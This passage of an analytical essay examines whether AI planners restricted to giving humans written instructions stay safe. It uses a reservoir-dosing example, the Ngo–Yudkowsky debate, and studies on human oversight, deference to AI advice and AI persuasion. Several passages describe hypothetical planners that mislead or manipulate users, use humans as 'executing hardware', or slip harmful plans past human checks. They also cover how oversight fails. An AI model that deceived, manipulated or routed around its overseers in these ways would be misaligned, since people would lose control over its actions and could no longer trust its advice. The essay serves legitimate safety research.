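The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it held for the galaxy. Because the argument is worded the same way for every task, something else has to show where it begins to hold. Ngo didn't think the dialogue had established whether it held for curing cancer.

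One commenter proposed that a task becomes dangerous as it gets harder and more entangled with the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard. Nobody gave an exact threshold. Another commenter gave an example he thought was definitely past the threshold, a company that has to make its money from an actual product in an established, competitive industry. He argued that an AI that can work out how to outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

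Other replies criticized the chess example. A chess program considers only moves on the board because its designers gave it nothing else to consider. An oracle that knew about the wider world and looked for the surest way to win might advise the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would conclude that the player knew about his affair there and would deliberately lose. Ngo agreed that more agent-like systems would do such tasks better, but he denied that a system had to be agent-like to do them very well. He therefore saw no reason to be confident that training for the task would produce an agent-like system.

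Ngo hoped for AI systems that would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He observed that humans came to dominate the planet without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had shaped their intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. Training might shape an AI the other way round. In his notes on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares guessed that Ngo accepted much of the argument about very powerful plans but doubted that anyone would need plans that powerful. A town certainly doesn't need such a plan to get clear water.

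Yudkowsky made an exception for theorem proving, near the easy end of the list. He thought a safe AI might be a lot easier to build if it only had to output machine-readable proofs. He and Ngo agreed that science was harder, partly because people have to understand and judge the results. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often design experiments, which is a kind of planning. Yudkowsky thought that finding patterns in data from a particle collider the AI had neither built nor run would be less dangerous than ordinary science, but he knew of no way to save the world with that ability alone.

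The output ban may conflict with this exception. A machine-readable proof is written for a computer to process, so a strict reading of the ban might forbid it and require a proof in prose. That would add a risk, because a prose proof might convince a human reader even if it is wrong, whereas a simple program can check a formal proof.

Soares suggested another way to see what makes a task hard. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he wrote that the world is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan for some tasks in advance. A biologist's complete plan would have to cover every possible result of every experiment, including results that call for new concepts. A reasoner, meaning any system that can think about what it observes, is a way of compressing such a plan, because it only has to work out responses to the results that actually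 occur.

An oracle faced with such a task might find no plan, or run out of memory and time. Soares expected any useful output to be either a plan that includes running a reasoner or a request that people keep consulting the oracle. In the second case, people would report each observation and receive one small step, probably without understanding its purpose. He allowed that a cure for cancer might need neither, if enough fast trial and error would find it.

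The commenters tested this on chess by asking whether a perfect book could enable a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world's best player. No book can cover every possible game, so it would have to steer Carlsen into positions where his replies were predictable. One commenter looked up a promising opening in a database, using Carlsen's own games for the first two moves and everyone's games for the rest. The chance that Black would give the expected reply six times in a row was

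0.73 × 0.72 × 0.83 × 1.00 × 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.20

After six moves, the book would still apply in about one game in five, and a typical game takes about 30. The commenter who had thought such a book might work gave up on that approach. A chess computer avoids this problem because it receives each new position. This supports Soares's claim that written plans soon stop applying, but it also shows that a task isn't dangerous just because it requires repeated consultation. Chess requires it as much as biology does, and chess programs are harmless because they deal only with a chessboard.

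### Judging a plan by reading it

Even if most workable plans were harmful, people would be safe if they could recognise those plans and refuse them. Yudkowsky questioned this safeguard in 2012 in his reply to Karnofsky. He argued that Karnofsky's short loop of code depended on four components that nobody had explained how to build. They would have to understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan without trying every possibility, and explain the plan to the user. He called them "magical", meaning only that their workings were still unspecified. People deciding whether to refuse a plan would rely most directly on the explanation.

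A planner's reasons may be impossible to follow even if it is honest. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, might tell a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If the player asked why, the true answer would be a search through billions of sequences of moves. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that outputs a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer. People reading the sequence couldn't verify that the protein would fold into the predicted shape, let alone that it would cure anyone.

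Yudkowsky thought the natural remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, would cause new failures because the planner's score would depend on what happens in the reader's mind. He borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner outputs a report that the patient will soon die of the disease and that nothing can be done. The report is 99.999% reliable, and the patient understands it perfectly. As the planner predicted, he kills himself in despair. The disease is gone at no cost, so the plan gets an excellent score.

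Other scoring rules fail differently. A planner scored on good outcomes but not on accuracy may mislead the user, as with the slanted description of the grass-strip plan. One scored on the user's happiness can score well by persuading them to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that gaps like these appear when someone tries to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics, though he didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain. Drexler's rule of scoring a plan by its results if followed would remove the reward for persuading the reader, but a designer would still need a way to measure whether the reader had understood.

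The protein example is weaker than it was in 2012. By the time of the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the program AlphaFold 2 could predict how proteins fold, so a biologist could check the planner's claim about folding with software the planner hadn't written. She could then make a small amount of the protein and test it on cells. Neither check requires her to understand how the planner found the sequence. Yudkowsky's argument is strong when people can only read a plan, but weaker when they can test its claims one at a time.

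How reliable the checks must be depends on how common harmful plans are, so the argument about checking can't be separated from Wentworth's. Suppose there are R harmful plans for every good one, and that a check accepts every good plan but also wrongly accepts a fraction e of the harmful ones. Then

harmful plans accepted per good plan accepted = R × e

A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* considered a check that misses one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, the check accepts 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. If there are 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, it accepts 10^44 harmful plans for each good one, so an accepted plan is almost certainly harmful.

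A more optimistic commenter thought such large numbers were misleading. He counted in bits, where each bit of information halves the remaining possibilities. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits if one in 100 is good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is, which seemed to him only a difference of degree. If people can tell good plans from bad ones, developers can train a model to imitate their judgments and use it to guide the search. Another commenter objected that one person, spending ten hours on each plan, would need about 100,000 years to review even a hundred million of them. The optimist answered that people can give useful judgments before a good plan turns up, by saying which of two bad plans is better. Researchers had taught an AI to do a backflip this way. He also admitted that 33 bits was far too low, and put the real number between 1,000 and 100,000 bits.

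They also disagreed about whether people could make up for a weak check by repeating it. If two checks each miss one harmful plan in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a million. But if two engineers trained at the same college both overlook the same trick, the second check adds nothing. A planner that searches hard for plans that pass will tend to find the mistakes its checkers share. Using different kinds of checks, such as having an engineer read the plan and then testing it on real water, is therefore worth more than having several engineers read it.

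Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that whoever decides to build such a planner should understand exactly what is gained by sending its plans through a human. He said he had thought about the question a good deal without making much progress on a precise answer. For the reservoir, part of the answer is that the staff can treat one small inlet, wait a week and measure the water before they treat the rest. If a plan has to work everywhere at the first attempt, they can't run such a trial and have to decide mostly from what the planner has written.

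## The argument that detailed instructions make people the autonomous component

One objection to the output ban would remain even if a trial on one small inlet showed that the reservoir plan works perfectly. A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, a LessWrong post of December 2021, wrote that separating planning from execution just gives the planner "humans as part of the initial plan executing hardware". This objection applies even if the planner is honest and its goal is harmless. If the planner can't supply software to measure the algae and pick each dose, it can supply instructions for a person to do it, so the ban moves the adaptive part of the plan to a person without removing it.

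The commenter thought that a capable enough AI could use people much as it might use robot arms. Another participant found such arguments shallow. Yudkowsky had said that a planner is one line of code away from dangerous, and the participant compared this to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone. That is true, but someone who knows how a gun works can also explain which operations are deadly and why. The remark about hardware needs a similar explanation, and the reservoir manual is a simple enough example to provide one.

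### Why the planner can't write out every case

Suppose the manual covers one summer and has twenty decision points, about one a week. At each point the operator measures the algae and finds a low, medium or high count. The number of different summers the operator could meet is

3^20 = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion. The figures are only illustrative, but a real waterworks would also measure temperature, nitrates and rainfall, which would make the number larger. A manual that gave each summer its own line, fifty to a page, would run to about 70 million pages. Ten summers would need 3^200 lines, or roughly 10^95, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

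In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described a system that makes up for shallow thinking with breadth. It might prove one hard theorem by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He thought this was plausible but was not sure it would work. Unlike such a system, a printed manual has no search process, so it must contain every case in advance if people are to use it without thinking. Another LessWrong commenter made the same point about plans in general, saying that people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it.

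A planner can keep a manual to a usable length by writing a compact table of rules, leaving some choices to the staff, or having the staff come back for further instructions. The table below compares these options with the banned software.

| Arrangement | What measures the algae | What determines the dose | What opens the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software controller | Sensor | Rules written beforehand | Motor |
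| Rule table | Operator | Rules written beforehand | Operator |
| Staff judgement | Operator | Operator's own judgement | Operator |
| Repeated consultation | Operator | Planner's answer to each report | Operator |

Supporters of the ban have staff judgement in mind. Under that arrangement, the operator is the autonomous component in the full sense, and is presumably someone the town trusts. The objection concerns the other two arrangements, where a person takes the measurements and turns the valves but the planner determines the dose.

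### A rule table is a program in plain language

A table can be short when most of the past doesn't matter. If the right dose depends only on this week's count, three rows are enough. If it depends on the last k weekly counts, the table needs 3^k rows, or 27 rows for three weeks and 243 for five. A short table works as long as the planner knows beforehand which few facts will matter. If a kind of algae arrives that the algicide doesn't kill, the operator will find a high count, look up "high", and pour in the same large dose every week all summer.

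An operator who keeps to the table repeats a cycle of measuring, looking up and dosing, as a software controller would. The two are alike because the mathematical idea of a program came from watching people do this sort of work. Herstad and Mørch, in *Mutual Configuration*, recount that Alan Turing based his universal computer of 1936 on human computers, as people who did calculations were then called, who worked by reading, writing, remembering and following rules. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's comment on Turing's machines: "these machines are humans who calculate."

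Turing also distinguished automatic machines, which work from complete instructions, from choice machines, which depend on an outside operator who can intervene during the computation. A manual with a dose for every count resembles an automatic machine, while one that leaves staff to "dose as needed" resembles a choice machine.

Some researchers on AI oversight model written instructions as programs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) represents a task as a machine M that can query an oracle O. "Oracle" here is a mathematical term for anything outside a program that answers its queries, and doesn't refer to an AI system. M stands for a set of rules and instructions in ordinary language, and O stands for human judgement and any other outside feedback. If a table leaves nothing to judgement, M never has to query O for it, and the person following the table is simply running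 a program.

An operator following a table is equivalent to software in the doses given, but not in speed. Software could adjust the valves at a thousand reservoirs every second, while the operator adjusts one valve once a week. The slower pace gives people more time to notice a mistake, so the ban has a benefit even when the operator decides nothing. That benefit lasts only as long as a person looks up the doses, and a coding model could turn the same table into a controller.

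### Asking the planner for the next step

Only one of the 3.5 billion possible summers will happen, so twenty exchanges are enough if the operator reports each count to the planner and receives the next dose. Soares expected planners to ask for this kind of repeated consultation whenever a task was too unpredictable to plan in full.

A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* showed how naturally such a request arises. An AI asked how to beat a chess grandmaster can't list a reply to every move, so the obvious plan is to push the queen's pawn, look at the board, and ask the AI for another plan. The commenter wondered whether an AI that only answers questions is allowed to give plans that refer back to itself. The output ban as worded allows them, because "ask again on Monday" is a step in a procedure, like "take a sample."

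Each answer on its own is harmless advice about one week's algicide, but together the answers act as a controller, with the planner choosing every action and the staff reporting conditions and carrying the actions out. An operator who applies each answer without question does the job of Tallinn's "master" program.

The arrangement can work this way even though nobody in it is a complete agent. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides agency into goals, planning capacity, awareness of the situation and the ability to carry out plans. Different parties can supply these, as when a firm hires management consultants. At the reservoir, the council supplies the goal, the planner does the planning, and the staff know the state of the water and can treat it. The post suggests that designers could choose such divisions deliberately, perhaps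 to avoid certain risks. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on each party being willing to withhold its part, and an operator who always carries out the plan adds no protection.

The rule table is also easier to review in advance than repeated consultation. A council that reads its 27 rows has seen every dose the plan can prescribe, and an engineer can test the table against last year's records. With repeated consultation, nobody can review the later steps at the start because they don't exist yet, but the staff get twenty chances to compare the planner's advice with its results and ask for reasons. The better choice therefore depends on whether the council will check a plan carefully at the start or the staff will keep paying attention throughout.

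### Measuring how much the staff decide

A long manual can leave a great deal open, and a single page can leave nothing. It is more informative to count the choices that remain. The usual unit is the bit, which is the amount of choice in one yes-or-no decision. Suppose the plan has twenty steps and the staff could carry out each one in eight ways. Eight options make 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the discretion in the whole plan is

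20 × 3 = 60 bits

This corresponds to 2^60, or about a billion billion, ways of carrying out the plan. If the manual fixes eighteen of the steps, the staff keep

2 × 3 = 6 bits

or 64 ways. These numbers are illustrative too. They show that a manual can leave a person in charge of every step and still remove nine-tenths of the discretion.

An honest planner has a good reason to fix steps in advance instead of leaving them to the operators. If operators choose correctly 95% of the time at each open step, their mistakes are independent, and any one mistake ruins the plan, then a plan with twenty open steps succeeds 0.95^20 of the time, or about 36%. If the planner correctly fixes eighteen of those steps, the plan succeeds 0.95^2 of the time, or about 90%. Fixing a step improves the plan whenever the planner's advance choice is more likely to be right than the operator's choice on the day. Operators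 keep the advantage on matters that nobody could foresee. On other matters, a better planner has reason to leave fewer steps open, so operators' discretion would tend to shrink just as planners become powerful enough to worry about.

The count has two weaknesses. It gives a choice between eight brands of sampling bottle the same 3 bits as a choice between eight doses, so anyone using it has to leave out choices that don't matter. It also includes options that staff have but may not use. Suppose the manual recommends one of the eight options, and staff pick it 90% of the time and choose evenly among the other seven the rest of the time. The standard formula for information then gives about 0.75 bits per step instead of 3, which reduces the total from 6 bits to about 1.5.

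The power to stop has to be counted separately. An operator who may halt the plan before any of its twenty steps, or let it finish, has 21 possibilities, which is about 4.4 bits. Adding these to the other 6 bits would give a total of roughly 10, but it would hide the difference between discretion, which lets the staff change what the plan does, and a veto, which only lets them end it. A waterworks employee whose manual fixes every step has no discretion but may have a veto. A contractor who can choose any method but would go bankrupt if she abandoned the job has discretion but no real veto. The value of a veto also depends on what happens after it is used. If the staff stop dosing in June, the town's algae return, but if they stop halfway through draining and cleaning the reservoir, the town may have no water.

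### Classifying the person's part

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which also uses machines with oracles, offers a more formal way to distinguish a person who makes decisions from one who only carries them out. In its model, a program runs until it passes a question to a human, then continues with whatever answer it gets. The human can also write an emergency stop symbol, which halts the program with no output.

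Their classification depends on what they call a real query. A question to the human is real if different answers lead the program down different paths and those paths don't all have the same set of possible results. The possibility of an emergency stop expressly doesn't count as one of those results, so their model also keeps the veto apart from the human's other contributions. They distinguish three levels of involvement and illustrate them with a route planner:

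- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The program shows the driver one route, to take or leave.
- In an *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end. The program shows several routes, perhaps labelled as fastest or most economical, and the driver picks one.
- In an *involved interaction* there are several, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, and the program asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end up suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

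An operator who applies a complete rule table is doing trivial monitoring in this sense, because she can use her judgement to stop the treatment but not to change it. If the planner offers the council three manuals, the council's choice of one is an endpoint action.

The definition makes it harder to disguise a passive role by adding questions. If a manual includes a question for the operator each morning about whether the water looks cloudy, but prescribes the same dose either way, the question isn't real. Chiodo and colleagues use an arithmetic example to show that such cases can be hard to spot. A program has to guess a number n, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. Learning whether m is even doesn't narrow down n, so that question isn't real. Learning afterwards whether k is even does narrow it down, because the two answers together determine whether n is even. But without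 the question about m, the question about k would not have been real either. An auditor therefore can't judge a manual by reading its questions one at a time.

Asking many questions doesn't guarantee deep involvement either. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a fixed list of questions is equivalent to one large question at the end. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions about the council's preferences amounts to choosing among 2^20 (1,048,576) manuals. The questions are much easier for people, since nobody could read a million manuals. But a council that answers them all on the first day has only chosen one of those manuals, and the plan then runs for ten years without the council's involvement. In a fuller involved interaction, the later questions depend on the earlier answers.

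Under the scheme, repeated consultation counts as an involved interaction, because the operator's twenty reports all change the doses and so are formally real queries. Chiodo and colleagues consider this level the most promising for safety, yet the operator may only be reading a gauge. The mathematics doesn't distinguish that from exercising judgement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which uses a similar model, lists sensor observations and search results alongside human judgement as things an oracle could supply.

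Chiodo and colleagues partly address this when they describe the human's role. They want people to do the part of the task that can't be automated, such as judgements about values, and they warn that a program could ask real but pointless questions like "What is 1+1?" For the output ban, this suggests counting only answers that an instrument couldn't have given. Twenty algae counts would then add nothing to the operator's score, but an answer about whether the town would accept losing some trout this year in return for clear water would raise it if the planner used that answer.

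The ban also gives people a job that a machine normally does in the model. In a route planner, the computer does the routine work and the driver supplies judgement when it is needed. At the waterworks, the operator does both. She acts as the computer when she looks up a dose, and as the oracle when the manual calls for her judgement. In these terms, the objection is that a detailed enough manual leaves her acting only as the computer.

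Chiodo and colleagues expect extra questions to make a system easier to understand, because each one reveals something about what the program is doing. They also expect the questions to make responsibility harder to assign, because the person's and the machine's contributions become difficult to separate. If the fish died after twenty exchanges, the town would have a complete log of counts and doses but might still be unable to say whose decision killed them.

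### How far people resemble hardware

A robot arm can't refuse an instruction, and it detects only what its sensors measure. An operator told to count algae may also smell something strange, see dead fish, or hear from a farmer that he has spilled a tank of slurry. She can then refuse to add the next dose and tell her manager why. She can do all this even if the manual doesn't call for it, which is why Chiodo and colleagues include uninvited interventions in their model.

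The commenter who called people hardware replied that human refusal matters only if the planner is bad at predicting humans. A competent planner would foresee which plans people would reject after reading them and print one they would accept, so their ability to refuse would change nothing. This argument doesn't apply to a planner that follows Drexler's rule and scores each plan as if people will follow it. The argument also assumes that the planner can foresee everything the staff will learn, but the farmer's spilled slurry wasn't in the data when the planner wrote the manual.

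Effective oversight requires more than the ability to refuse. Chiodo and colleagues adopt four conditions for it from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. An operator given only a table of doses may have the power to stop but not know when to use it. If the manual also explains what each dose is for and what should happen afterwards, she still has no discretion, but her veto is much more useful. Defenders of the ban could reasonably ask for such explanations, though the planner would write them.

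A veto is also less useful when there is little time to use it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, ready in theory to take over. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the employee. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. She had a veto throughout, but it was almost useless by the time the warning came. Reservoir staff have days to react, so their veto is more useful, but ten uneventful years could dull their attention far more than 19 minutes dulled hers.

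In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated credit scoring as a solely automated decision, even though banks made the final choice about whether to lend. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, calculated the probability that people would repay loans and sent the scores to the banks. The banks could have disregarded the scores, but the court ruled as it did because they relied on them so heavily. The objection to the output ban needs the same kind of evidence about what people do in practice. Whether the waterworks staff act as the plan's hardware depends on whether they question doses that look wrong, which is a matter more for studies of how people follow instructions than for definitions.

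People can also be less reliable than hardware because they don't always do what the procedure requires. In April 2025 an AI-assisted scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men for a further check, but nobody passed a metal detector over them, and they got in with guns. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm sent an employee the word "fire" but no exact location, and the guard he telephoned climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Lapses like these count against the idea that a manual and its reader are equivalent to a program. They would sometimes save the town from a bad dose, but they don't depend on whether the dose is bad, so they would spoil good ones just as often.

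## Whether people can and will carry out AI instructions as written

People can carry out an AI's plan as a machine would only if they follow it without much question and have the skill to do what it says. Recent evidence about obedience comes mostly from puzzles, chat records and political arguments, and the best evidence about skill comes from a laboratory. None of it comes from a waterworks, so applying it to the reservoir takes some guesswork.

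### Following advice that is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people check AI advice by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they took it. The three experiments included 1,372 people and used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

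A chatbot built on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on just over half the questions. They followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, compared with 71.0% for people with access when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

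The 79.8% figure makes people look more obedient than they were, because the chatbot's wrong answer was one that many of them would have given anyway. The accuracy scores allow a rough correction. Access to a wrong chatbot reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, but people opened it on only 52.8% of those questions. If it had no effect on the questions where they left it closed, the loss on the questions where they opened it was

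(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

Of every 100 wrong answers people read, they adopted about 80. On their own, they would have got about 27 of those 80 questions right and the other 53 or so wrong. The 27 are the clearer sign of obedience. The 53 also count against the output ban, since a waterworks operator who would have made the planner's mistake herself is unlikely to catch it.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

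The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The third, with 450 people, offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. A good overseer rejects wrong advice much more often than right advice, so the difference between the two rejection rates is the most useful figure. The table gives both rates for the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

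| Condition | Rejected right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 7.3% | 20.2% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 19.7% | 25.4% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 27.7% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 34.5 |

People under a time limit rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice, so their rejections were useless as oversight. But some of them may have run out of time, and the time limit's effect on this difference wasn't statistically reliable. Reward and feedback had a much clearer effect, more than doubling the rejection of wrong advice. People also rejected right advice slightly less often, but they still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers they read.

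At these rates, human checking is much better at catching a plan that is bad throughout than one that depends on a single bad step. Suppose the staff accept each bad step 80% of the time, their chances of noticing different steps are independent, and they stop to review the whole plan as soon as they notice one. A plan with one bad step then gets through 80% of the time, while a plan with five gets through 0.8^5 of the time, or about 33%. With the acceptance rate from the reward condition, a plan with five bad steps gets through only about 6% of the time.

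Reservoir staff have more than 20 cents at stake, but they rarely get such quick feedback. Algae respond to a dose over days, and the harm from a bad dosing policy might take a season to show. Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with feedback, so their results can't show whether high stakes alone would make staff careful.

People also varied in how much they relied on AI. Those who trusted it more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. A water authority that wanted a sceptical operator could probably find one, but it might also be tempted to hire people who follow the manual with the least friction.

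The main limits of these experiments are that they used short puzzles in a single session and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. A planner worth using would be right far more often, which would give its users better reason to trust it and less practice at spotting errors. Experience could also teach them where it tends to fail. Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust grows or shrinks with use.

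An operator often needs to notice that she doesn't know whether a dose is right, so that she can stop and ask someone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. The stakes had some effect on whether people let the advice replace their judgement. The AI in the study was almost always wrong, by design, so the result might not hold for an adviser that is usually right. The researchers also didn't directly measure whether people checked the advice elsewhere.

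*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) draws on interviews and group discussions, and gives some idea of how checking breaks down over a longer project. In it, software engineering students describe how they stopped evaluating what an AI produced and then relied on it more. One student used AI for unfamiliar parts of a project, and it changed so many things at once that the student found it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Another could not work out an error until they asked a different model, which explained it clearly. A novice developer felt ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge. The researchers think such feelings left students with less reason to break the habit. The study is qualitative, so it can suggest how reliance deepens but not how often.

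### Scripts that people use unchanged

Records of ordinary conversations show people acting on AI instructions in their own lives, where mistakes can matter more than in a quiz. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Two of the paper's four authors, including the first, listed Anthropic as their affiliation. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. Over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

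Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, judge by values that aren't theirs, or act against their own values. They call the risk from handing value-laden decisions or actions to the AI "action distortion potential." Its most common form was complete scripting, in which the AI wrote something ready to use and the user appeared to use it unchanged.

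In one group of conversations, the AI scripted romantic messages for users, specifying the exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three to four hours before replying. Users chose to keep consulting it. They sent the messages with few or no changes, reported each reply and came straight back for the next message, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. Other users asked for scripts for job interviews, legal documents and family disputes. Users accepted the scripts more often than they pushed back, but they pushed back more often about scripts than about moral verdicts they had asked the AI for.

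Severe cases of each of the three kinds of risk were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers found evidence that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In the examples they describe, people had sent a message that the AI wrote or coached and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

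That figure is probably too low even as a measure of regret, because it leaves out anyone who regretted a message later and never told the chatbot. It also doesn't measure obedience, since someone who follows forty steps to repair a pump and is pleased with the result isn't counted. The analysis screened out purely technical conversations, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly don't treat deference as harmful in itself. They found some risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. The low figure for software could mean that programmers keep control of their work, or just that their work seldom involves personal values. The objection to the output ban is about people who are content to obey, such as a waterworks operator who might follow the dosing manual for ten years without regretting it.

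Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Training a planner on such ratings would therefore reward it for writing complete scripts. The share of risky conversations in feedback data rose from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

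### Persuading people to accept a plan

An operator gets the manual only if the council adopts the plan, so the planner's ability to persuade matters too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI that argued for it. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat about a neutral topic.

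AI models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

In a fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

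The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received another eight hours of coaching. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

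This gives supporters of the output ban a reason to care about the length of the planner's answers. Forty pages of claims could win over the reservoir council even if many of them were false, although the experiments tested conversations, not documents. A council could ask for short proposals and take its time over them. That might remove the advantage of volume, but the planner would still be persuasive, because the slowed-down AI persuaded people about as much as the coached debaters did.

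Most of the effect also faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One impressive presentation is therefore unlikely to keep a council committed to a plan for ten years, but a planner that the staff consult every week has many chances to renew its influence.

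The researchers had instructed the AI models to persuade. A planner that follows Drexler's rule, and scores plans as if people will follow them, is not instructed to do so. The experiments therefore show what developers would have to keep out of the planner's advice, but not what it would do by default. Agreeing with a policy is also easier than carrying one out, though the donations show that persuasion can affect behaviour too.

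In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code. A single refusal like this shows that a human check can work. Finding out how often it works would require a rejection rate from a sample that includes both sound and harmful proposals.

### Whether people can do what the manual says

An operator who is willing to follow an AI's instructions may still lack the skill to carry them out. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None built one from written sources alone, and the scientists who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The usual explanation is tacit skill, meaning know-how that people can't fully put into words. This suggests that no manual can enable an untrained person to do skilled physical work,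 whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Collins's case is a limited guide here, because readers can ask an AI as many questions as they like, which they can't do with a scientific paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether being able to ask questions makes up for missing skill. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Each person worked alone on five laboratory tasks, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

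Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

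Other measures were more favorable to AI. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. After the trial, they combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62.

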